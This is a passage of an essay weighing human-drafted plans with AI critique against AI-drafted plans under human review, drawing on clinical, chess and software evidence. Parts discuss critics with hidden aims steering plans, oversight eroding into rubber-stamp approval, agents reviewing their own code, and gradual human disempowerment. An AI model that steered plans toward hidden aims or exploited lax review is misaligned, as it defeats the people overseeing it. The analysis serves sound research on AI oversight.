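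With a checklist, people write the questions in advance and the critic answers them. This helps limit the critic's steering because the author can check the answers. If the critic reports that a museum closes on Mondays, she can look it up, but she can't look up whether a draft is "good enough". The checklist doesn't reduce the information she gets from the critic, since 20 yes-or-no answers carry as much as 20 verdicts. But it leaves out faults that its writers didn't foresee, and a more capable critic is most valuable for finding those.

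Using several critics makes it harder for one of them to steer the plan, especially if the author acts only on objections that at least two of three critics raise. But she will then miss faults that only one critic notices. If each critic independently has a 40% chance of finding a certain fault, at least one of the three will find it 78% of the time, but two or more will find it only 35% of the time. The critics also have to be independent. Three copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots, and if one has hidden aims, the others probably do too.

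Using several critics might also keep authors from converging on the same ideas. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single assistant may pull many writers towards similar ideas, and that several could widen the range but can also distract or overload people.

An organisation could instead have one AI system attack the draft and another defend it. The defender would tell the author when an objection was false or trivial, and the critic could still say anything. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers some support, since its human judges corrected mistaken views after reading opposing arguments. This keeps more of the critic's useful help than the other restrictions do, but the author has twice as much to read. She also has to tell which side is right, and an author who can't judge whether a bridge design is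 safe may be no better at judging an argument about it between two AI systems.

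## How much plan quality is lost when people draft?

Restrictions that stop a critic from taking over a plan also limit how much it can improve the plan. But even an unrestricted critic that plans better than the drafter usually achieves only part of the improvement it would have made by writing the plan itself, because it starts from somebody else's draft.

Suppose the best holiday for the family going to Lisbon is in a rented house near the beach at Cascais, a train ride away, where the children could swim and the grandfather wouldn't have to climb hills. An AI critic that reads the woman's draft will notice the closed museum and the missing lift, but it is less likely to suggest another town, because her choice of a flat in the old town isn't a mistake. An AI planner that started from her goals might have compared both places.

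Suppose a plan can earn up to 50 points for its approach and 50 for its details. Her draft earns 25 and 30, and the AI's plan would have earned 40 and 45. If the critique brings her details up to the AI's standard but leaves her approach alone, her total rises from 55 to 70, while the AI's plan would have scored 85. She has recovered half of the gap, and more criticism of her details won't recover the rest.

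An AI critic can advise an author to start again, and sometimes it should. But the author can't judge that advice unless the critic describes the alternative, which means writing at least the outline of a plan. She may also be reluctant to abandon a draft she has just spent an evening on. The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds, and the doctors who drafted first closed only part of the gap between their scores and the AI's. AI-written plans can go through the same critique, so critique gives human drafts no special advantage.

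### Three drafts or a thousand

AI would have an advantage even if its average draft were no better than a person's, because it can write many more drafts. Suppose draft quality follows a bell curve with the same average and spread for people and AI. People write three drafts, the AI writes 1,000, and a judge who can see the true quality of each draft picks the best from each group. The best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations better than a typical draft, which puts it ahead of about 80% of all drafts. The best of 1,000 is on average about 3.24 standard deviations better, which puts it ahead of more than 99.9%.

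Real judges can't see true quality directly, so their expected gain is a perfect judge's gain multiplied by the correlation between their scores and true quality. If that correlation is 0.5 (1 would be perfect and 0 would be guessing), both gains halve, to 0.42 and 1.62.

The judge's mistakes also matter more as the search gets bigger. If each score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, then error accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores and, on average, three-quarters of the winner's apparent lead. The table gives all values in standard deviations of true quality.

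| Number of drafts | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with a 0.5 judge | Error in the winner's favour with a 0.5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 4.86 |

This somewhat strengthens the case for human drafting. When plans are hard to judge in advance, as research ideas seem to be, half or more of the benefit of the AI's huge output disappears. Going from three drafts to ten helps almost as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A perfect judge would need only 12 drafts to do as well as the weaker judge does with 1,000, so an organisation might gain more from better judges than from more drafts. The winning plan will also look far better than it is, which may be partly because it has features that appeal to the judge without improving it.

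But with the weaker judge, the AI's lead is still 1.2 standard deviations, the difference between a plan better than 66% of drafts and one better than 95%. The example assumes that AI drafts are no better on average than people's. If they are better, the lead would grow, and it would grow further if a busy person wrote one draft instead of three.

Assuming that scoring errors follow a bell curve favors the AI, because it makes enormous errors very rare. An average gain also doesn't measure the chance of a disaster.

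### Checking clinicians in Nairobi

The best field evidence on AI critics comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 of its clinics. Penda had given a randomly chosen half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult. The clinicians were clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

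The clinicians examined patients, ordered tests, and chose diagnoses and treatments as usual. As they filled in each part of the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked it and returned a green tick, a yellow bell or a red warning. They had to acknowledge a red warning, but they could leave their decision unchanged. This is close to the human-proposer arrangement, except that the critic comments at every step rather than on a finished plan.

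A panel of doctors then reviewed the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Those who had it made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. This was a real improvement from a poor starting point. The study's figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so most of them were still there. (When two doctors reviewed the same visit, they often disagreed about whether there was an error, so the true rates are uncertain.)

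Clinicians didn't always act on the warnings. By the end of the study, 20% of visits in the AI group finished with a red warning unresolved, compared with 40% in the other group, where the software recorded its warnings but didn't display them. The critic also missed errors. The reviewing doctors found an error in 34% of the treatments it had last rated green.

Late criticism was especially hard to use. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and was uncomfortable taking them back, so Penda moved the checks earlier. Planners in other fields probably have the same trouble once they have presented a draft to a boss or a client.

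One benefit of drafting is that the clinicians seem to have learned from criticism of their plans, which they could hardly have done if the AI had written them. In the AI group, the share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it hardly changed in the other group.

OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at 16 Penda clinics that tested whether the tool improved patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers found that the estimate favoured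 the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because failures were rare, the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

Experts did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged about 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in just 28.4%. In the earlier study, Penda had coached clinicians to respond to warnings and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The trial added no such incentives, so it may better show what happens when an organisation simply installs a critic.

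The tool may still have mattered a great deal to a few patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the tool with helping her catch a heart problem she would have missed on any other day, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A trial that counts treatment failures within 14 days could easily miss a benefit like this.

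Neither study tested the AI alone, so they don't show how far the clinicians' final plans fell short of what the AI would have written. The AI also couldn't have worked alone in that clinic, because someone had to physically examine the patients.

### Teams and the better partner

To measure the quality loss directly, researchers have to test people, AI, and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23.

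When people were better than the AI, working together improved on their results by 0.46, but when the AI was better, working together was worse than leaving it alone, by 0.54. One of the underlying studies found both effects with the same experimental design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

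In the experiments where the AI was better, people working with it scored 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI alone. As a rough estimate, they closed 58% of the gap of about 1.28 between people alone and the AI alone. The doctors who drafted first closed the same share, but the match must be partly luck, because the 58% is an average over very different tasks.

Planning could turn out better or worse than this. In most of the experiments, the AI gave people a complete answer that they could adopt, so an AI that only found faults might recover less of the lost quality. But about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Only 34 of the 370 results involved creating something, as planning does, and there people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between it and the loss of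 0.27 on decisions was statistically significant.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it is likely to make care worse. They cite the meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. They concede that most of the evidence on medical AI comes from simulated cases. One of the four runs a health AI company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

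John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, disagreed. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show whose decisions are better. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician gives a different reason for caution, based on medicine's long experience of trying to improve the quality of care. In the Penda trial, for example, better treatment plans on paper did not lead to detectably better health.

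The AI systems in the meta-analysis are now old. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and more than 420 people recruited online. Both answered questions that tested knowledge, reasoning, reading of long texts and detection of deception. The AI got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. A combined system, which chose between the two answers according to how confident each side was, got 69.3%.

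People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers could have brought accuracy to about 78%. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the system had little basis for deciding which questions to hand to people. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. This is frustrating because people and the AI noticed different things on those tasks. In one set of conversations, people caught social manipulation while the AI caught technical threats.

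The participants weren't experts, who might have added more. The study was also far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 percentage points from no gain. Still, it shows how human drafts could contain the better answer about one time in 11 and yet be almost useless, because nobody can tell which drafts those are.

### Chess

Chess engines are programs that analyse positions and choose moves. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, engines and teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-machine teams consistently came first, even though engines already played better than any person.

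Shoresh and Loewenstein then simulated such teams. One program, Maia, imitated strong amateurs, and another, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. When their moves differed, a third program chose between them. Against the same opponent, Maia alone scored 40% of the available points and Leela alone scored 35%, but the pair scored 54% with the best realistic chooser. This gain shrank and then vanished as the researchers substituted stronger versions of Leela. A chooser that could simulate the rest of the game, including the opponent's replies, still produced a large gain, so the weaker player was still contributing some valuable moves that no realistic chooser could pick out.

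Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, suggest that the decline occurs because, as an engine's lead over a person grows, the person has fewer chances to improve its moves but can still make them worse. They expect people to remain useful at other levels, such as setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

Correspondence chess is the best place to see what people still add, because players have days to think about a move and may use any engine. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship using something like the human-proposer arrangement. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) describes the new moves and long manoeuvres in some of his recent wins as his own ideas, which he checked by computer. He thought engines were weak at long-term planning when the pawns were locked in place.

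He is gloomier in an article for a computer games journal, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In a 2017 game, he could still surprise the Russian champion with a move that people and engines had both missed. After much stronger engines based on neural networks arrived, he won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

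One of Edwards's games in that final shows how little room was left. He spent about 40 moves shuffling his pieces to lure an enemy pawn forward, and it advanced part of the way. But he estimated that the next step would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried a different plan, and the game still ended in a draw.

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by November 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments were draws. Organisers were about to test a scoring system that would rank some draws above others. With so many draws, human input makes very little visible difference to the results. But this isn't evidence that people make the play worse, since a brilliant human plan and the engine's first suggestion will usually both earn half a point.

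People disagree about how far this applies outside chess. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years. A commenter objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that Garry Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had praised human-machine chess teams, shouldn't have generalised from them either. This is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection.

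Chess suits machines unusually well. Both players want to win, the rules never change, and the whole position is on the board, so a person has no private information to contribute. An engine can play millions of practice games and find out at once who won each one. Its scores are therefore an excellent guide to the quality of a move, and almost all of the improvement it finds by searching harder is real. A family holiday or a hospital's budget has none of these features, so people may keep contributing to such plans for much longer.

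Even so, evidence that human drafts improve plans now is only weak evidence that they will do so in five years. In chess, teams of people and engines kept beating engines alone for several years after engines had overtaken people, but then the teams lost that advantage.

### What a human draft can still add

A human draft is most useful when the writer knows something the AI doesn't and wouldn't think to mention it, as with the cousin in Lisbon. The critic at Penda saw only what the clinicians typed. Private knowledge also has to be worth more than the quality the draft loses elsewhere. In the example with the weaker judge, it would have to be worth at least 1.2 standard deviations. Knowing about the cousin might be worth that much, but knowing a good restaurant probably wouldn't.

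People may also need to draft when they disagree about the goal. Suppose a town owns an empty site, where half the council wants flats and the other half wants a park. An AI could write 1,000 plans for the site, but it couldn't identify the best one until somebody decided how many flats a park was worth. If it picked a trade-off itself, it would settle the argument without anyone noticing. If the councillors decided on the trade-off first, they would need to write only the goal and could leave the plan to the AI. But people often don't know what they want until they try to work out the details, and for them drafting is part of choosing the goal.

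The third benefit is variety. A thousand drafts from one AI model may be much less varied than a thousand independent drafts, and AI research ideas already seem to cover less ground than people's. Suppose the AI's drafts share so many assumptions that the quality of any two has a correlation of 0.75. Quality within a batch would then vary only half as much as it would among independent drafts. Even with a perfect judge, the best of 1,000 would on average be only 1.62 standard deviations better than a typical draft, instead of 3.24.

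A single human draft that didn't share those assumptions would then have about an 11% chance of beating all 1,000. If the AI's drafts were independent, the human draft's chance would be one in 1,001. This is a good reason to have a person write one of the candidates, but not to make everyone start from that person's draft, which would usually be worse than the AI's best. Somebody also has to recognise the human draft when it is better, and Xu and colleagues' system could rarely do that.

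## How much time is lost when people draft?

AI drafts plans much faster than people do, but the time an organisation loses by having people draft also depends on how long somebody would spend reviewing the AI's plan. The delay matters more when the rest of the project is short. Ten hours of planning adds little to a project that takes a year, but it greatly delays one that AI could otherwise finish in an afternoon.

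In 1967, the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a part that takes a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. This formula is known as Amdahl's law.

If a project takes 10 hours to plan and 90 hours to execute, AI that executes 100 times faster cuts the 90 hours to 0.9. The total falls from 100 hours to 10.9, about a 9-fold gain. Even instant execution would give only a 10-fold gain, because the planning would still take 10 hours.

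If AI also drafts the plan in 0.1 hours and a person reviews it for 2 hours, the total is 3 hours and the gain is 33-fold. But if adequate review takes 8 hours, the total is 9 hours and the gain is only 11-fold, not much better than with a human drafter.

The time lost to human drafting is therefore the time a person takes to draft, including reading the AI's critique and revising, minus the time it would take to review an AI's plan adequately. In the example, drafting takes 10 hours, so the loss is 8 hours if a 2-hour review is enough and 2 hours if review takes 8. If reviewers needed 12 hours to work out the reasons for an AI's plan and check it for hidden faults, having a person write it would save time.

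A loss of 8 hours is a small part of a 100-hour project but most of a 10.9-hour one, so human drafting takes up a larger share of a project's time as AI speeds up everything else. Drafting also limits how many projects people can handle. Someone with 40 hours a week can draft four of these plans or could review 20 at two hours each. If each review took eight hours, they could review only five.

### What happened in software

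Software is the best field for testing this, because programmers have largely moved from writing code to specifying what they want and reviewing what AI writes. Reviewing code, like reviewing a plan, raises the problem of checking work that somebody else drafted. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that review used to keep pace because a senior programmer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but AI now writes code faster than anyone can read it.

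LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports that a 741% increase in code led to only a 20% increase in releases. Amdahl's law would give that result if writing code had been about 19% of the work and everything else took as long as before. That may not be the whole explanation, since some of the extra code could have been useless. But Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, also blames the steps after coding, which people still do.

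Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared hundreds of companies before and after they adopted AI tools. In data up to March 2026, AI agents increased lines of code by 30%, but the number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a newer version of the research, with data up to August. Lines of code rose 44% and finished tasks rose 13.7%, though the increase in finished tasks was a borderline result. Pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for review, took 56.1% longer to be approved.

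The newer version also estimates that companies put 22.7% less labour into coding and 43.4% more into review. Suppose a team used to spend 60 hours a week on coding and 20 on review. It would save about 13.6 hours of coding but spend 8.7 more on review, using up nearly two-thirds of the saving. Counting only the coding hours would make the time saved by AI drafting look almost three times as large as it was.

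Reviewers at these companies don't seem to have become careless. They wrote 38.6% more comments per change, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the research. However, all of these companies paid for software to analyse their engineers' work, so they are probably more disciplined than most.

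Chen and Stratton also simulated software output over the next five years. By 2031, it would rise 57.8% if review stayed at its current pace, and 341.4% if review sped up as much as coding. A five-year simulation based on a few years of data is only a rough guide, but it shows how much output can depend on a slow step such as review.

### A company that reviewed less

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told them to double their output of pull requests. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

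The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share they commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people still commented on more of them than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Over the same period, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

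The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, in which case adequate review takes less time than people used to spend on it. The damage may also take longer to appear. He and his colleagues see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that their measures miss some defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

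AI agents may not be the only cause of the fall in human review at such firms. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents were introduced in 103 code repositories. Reviews changed in the same way in repositories without agents, although programmers there may have used AI in ways that left no record.

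*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of the accepted pull requests from coding agents in its sample were merged within six minutes of submission. Accepted requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. A few minutes might be enough for a programmer who had read the code before submitting it, but these records don't show how often that happened.

Handing review to AI doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey paid for by a company that sells AI review. In it, 47% of engineers and managers said their organisations relied on agents to review code the same agents had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review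 Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. But teams with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to try AI review, which could hide a benefit.

### Is quick approval a fair comparison?

People often save time by approving an AI's work without reading it closely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and over time many stop paying close attention.

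If 93% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept 93% of requests. That acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether users are careless or whether they catch the harmful requests. A better test is to plant known faults and count how many people notice them, as in the classroom experiment where students accepted 65% of flawed suggestions.

Users can also let Claude Code run without asking permission at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced some step-by-step approval with watching the agent and interrupting it.

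The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. Agents have improved since then, so the typical turn may also be longer now. Watching an agent work is effective when a mistake is easy to see and undo, as it often is in code. It is less useful for a plan whose faults will show only after months of work.

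Drafting should be compared with a review that leaves plans equally safe. Suppose one in 20 of an AI's plans has a serious fault, and an eight-hour review catches 90% of these faults, a two-hour review 60%, and a ten-minute skim 10%. Serious faults would then remain in 0.5%, 2% and 4.5% of the approved plans, respectively. If 2% of human-drafted plans still had serious faults after an AI critique, drafting should be compared with the two-hour review, and would take eight hours longer. If only 0.5% did, it should be compared with the eight-hour review, and would take two hours longer. Comparing a careful human draft with the ten-minute skim would ignore the extra faults that the skim misses.

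An organisation that is willing to approve AI plans after a skim should also consider letting people write rough drafts in an hour. If it requires 10 hours of care from drafters but only 10 minutes from reviewers, it can't use the difference to conclude that human drafting is slow.

Review time may also depend on what people have drafted before. In the newer version of Chen and Stratton's research, reviewers already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. If they know it because they used to write it, review will get slower once they stop writing code, and AI drafting will save less time. But Osmani says programmers used to learn how a system fitted together by reading each other's changes, so careful reviewers might keep enough of the knowledge they need. People who just click to approve probably won't.

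### Fast decisions, many decisions and slow decisions

Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can draft them. Anthropic found in its records that AI agents were being used to trade cryptocurrency for profit, although it couldn't tell whether the trades were real. An agent that trades on price changes lasting a few seconds can't wait ten minutes for a person to write each trade, or even a minute for a person to approve it, so AI drafting with human approval has no advantage over human drafting here. People have to set limits in advance, such as what the agent may buy and how much money it may lose. They can take a week to draft those limits without slowing any trades.

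Whether a decision belongs in this group depends on how long it can wait. An AI tool may write a battle plan in seconds even when the commander doesn't need it that quickly, so judging by the tool's speed would put too many decisions in the group.

Human drafting usually wastes the most time when an organisation needs many plans at once. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that now checks more than 25,000 changes a day and approves many without human review.

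Many of the changes come from an AI agent that follows a "runbook", a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job, such as removing code that no longer does anything. Runbooks with a good safety record can put through up to 2,000 changes a day. Planning that many changes by hand would take 167 hours at five minutes each, and reviewing them would take 67 hours at two minutes each. But if an engineer spent eight hours drafting one runbook, that would average 14 seconds per change over its first 2,000 changes.

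When there are many similar jobs, people can keep some of the drafting by writing one plan that covers all of them. The AI fills in the details of each change, so it has more room to make mistakes. Meta lets changes from a runbook go through without human review only if the runbook has caused no service failures in the past 60 days and people have rarely undone or rejected its changes. It also blocks runbooks that target sensitive areas.

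Meta reports that changes going through the automatic system caused failures at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. The system picks low-risk changes and sends the others to people, so the lower rate doesn't show that automatic review is better than human review. It does suggest that people can spend their reading time on the changes that need it. A hospital with 2,000 very different patients couldn't save time this way, because a single treatment plan wouldn't suit them all.

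Drafting time hardly matters for rare, slow decisions. In He and colleagues' study, the technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling pull requests, and the company took ten months to reach it. An extra week of drafting would have added only about 2% to that time. The target counted accepted pull requests, so it didn't reflect that people were reviewing less of the code. The extra week might have led to a better target, which would have been worth far more than the delay.

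But some rare decisions have to be made quickly. A surgeon may see a certain injury once in a career and have only minutes to plan the operation. Decisions that are slow now can also speed up. Much of the company's ten months went on people gradually learning to use AI. If AI could carry out a similar change in a week, a week of human drafting would double the total time.

AI can't speed up every kind of execution, though. If a town has to wait two years for a bridge's permits and then weeks for the concrete to harden, it loses little time when its engineers spend an extra week on the plan.

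## Can human drafting survive competition?

A town can have its engineers write the plan for a bridge even if AI would write it faster, because no other town is competing to build that bridge. Companies, armies and laboratories do have rivals. If a firm's staff spend extra hours on every plan and the plans are slightly worse, a rival that leaves the drafting to AI can charge less or deliver sooner, and the firm could go out of business even if its managers are right that human drafting is safer.

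### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen, who doubted that human-machine chess teams would last, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. A tool works out which action would score best and shows it to a person, who decides whether to take it, whereas an agent takes the action itself.

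In Karnofsky's example of a tool AI, Google Maps proposes a route and the driver approves it, so the AI drafts the plan. Under human drafting, the driver would choose the route and the map would show the traffic jams. If tools are too slow to compete with agents, human drafting, which leaves more of the planning to people, should do even worse.

Branwen first makes an economic argument, applying Amdahl's law to the people who supervise AI. The better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing them, until doing so is worthwhile even if the AI is worse in some other respects. Branwen adds that the US Air Force had trouble hiring enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs the workload was leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly checking them. Customers also tend to want results more than advice, just as someone who opens a map wants to be at the destination.

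The essay's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, began by learning to predict the moves in human games, and became better than any person only after it started playing against itself. A program that studied recordings of random robot-arm movements would see hardly any successful grips, but one that controls the arm can build on the attempts that nearly work. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

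This second argument weakens the case for human drafting less than the first. A firm can train an AI by letting it act and then use it only as a critic, much as correspondence chess players check their ideas with engines that learned by playing against themselves. The firm's critic would then be as intelligent as its rival's planner. The firm would still lose whatever the AI could have learned from carrying out its own plans at that firm, which might matter a lot in a business unlike any other.

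Branwen's prediction about which products companies would build has held up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI labs are now trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. But Branwen also allows that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain. Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that AI tools for narrow jobs would win economically despite the advantages of agents. Even if he is right, writing plans could be one of those narrow jobs.

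### Does unsafe AI lose customers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. Their main example is the driverless car. Waymo, known for its caution, became the leader. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was about to shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety and the threat of losing a licence both contributed to these results.

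Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and they also differed in money, technology and luck. Even if the explanation is right, Waymo won with a car that plans its own route and steers itself, so competition favored safety without keeping the human driver. A market that rewards safe results will reward human drafting only if it is the cheapest way to get them.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a person has to approve every AI decision, the person usually either becomes a rubber stamp or loses to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what an AI system can access, and automatic shut-offs. Drafting takes more of people's time than approval does, so their reasoning also counts against human drafting, at least for routine plans. But they expect specifying what AI should do to become a larger part of human work, and a detailed specification can come close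 to a plan.

They also argue that races to cut safety are an old problem with a known solution. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats and mines all went through one because the companies didn't pay for the harm they caused. Once regulation made them pay, the race stopped. The exception they discuss is social media, where regulators have been slow to act and researchers still disagree about how much harm the products do. A flawed five-year plan may be closer to social media, because its failure is harder to trace than a car crash. By the time the plan fails, a firm can blame the economy, the staff who carried it out, or the previous chief executive.

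### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and states will need people less and be under less pressure to treat them well. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or deceives anyone.

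In their account, firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that hand over decisions, perhaps until they can no longer compete. States that rely on people for defence or economic planning fall behind states that don't. A firm that expects AI to take over a kind of work also stops training people for it, which makes the takeover more likely. This seems especially relevant to drafting. If a company expects AI to write all its plans in five years, it has little reason to teach junior staff to write them now, and after a disaster it might have nobody who could take the job back.

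People could pass laws to keep themselves involved, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies will use their growing wealth to influence both the laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They also point out that such measures can create new dependence. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people become more dependent on the state even as it needs them less.

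Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, gives several objections to the idea that all of humanity would lose power in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If people no longer earn wages, the income from AI still goes to the owners of capital, who are human. A few people could end up with enormous power, but humans would still hold it. For everyone to lose power, the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would also have to compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, even though honest AI advisers could warn them. These leaders would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson guesses that if people solve the technical problem of making AI do what they want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

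Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. If the AI is more competent than people and shares their goals, refusing to hand over could be a grave mistake. The value of human drafting also depends on whether the AI shares those goals, since most of the special protection it offers is against planners with hidden aims. But a firm under competitive pressure may not wait to find out, and Davidson accepts that competition can make misaligned AI much harder to deal with.

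Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide towards disaster with little resistance, whereas real societies argue, organise, strike and sometimes reverse course. Nuclear power, an example Narayanan and Kapoor use to make a different point, provoked a backlash that badly held it back in many countries. It is less clear that a backlash against AI would protect human drafting. People might fight to keep their jobs or their doctors but not care who writes a company's logistics plan.

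These objections make the loss of all human influence look far from inevitable, but they give much less reason to think an ordinary firm will keep writing its own plans. Davidson's leaders can cooperate because there are few of them and they have a lot to lose. A market can contain thousands of firms, none of which endangers humanity by giving up drafting. AI took over most of the coding at the software company after its technology chief set a target for output.

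### When the firm doesn't pay for the disaster

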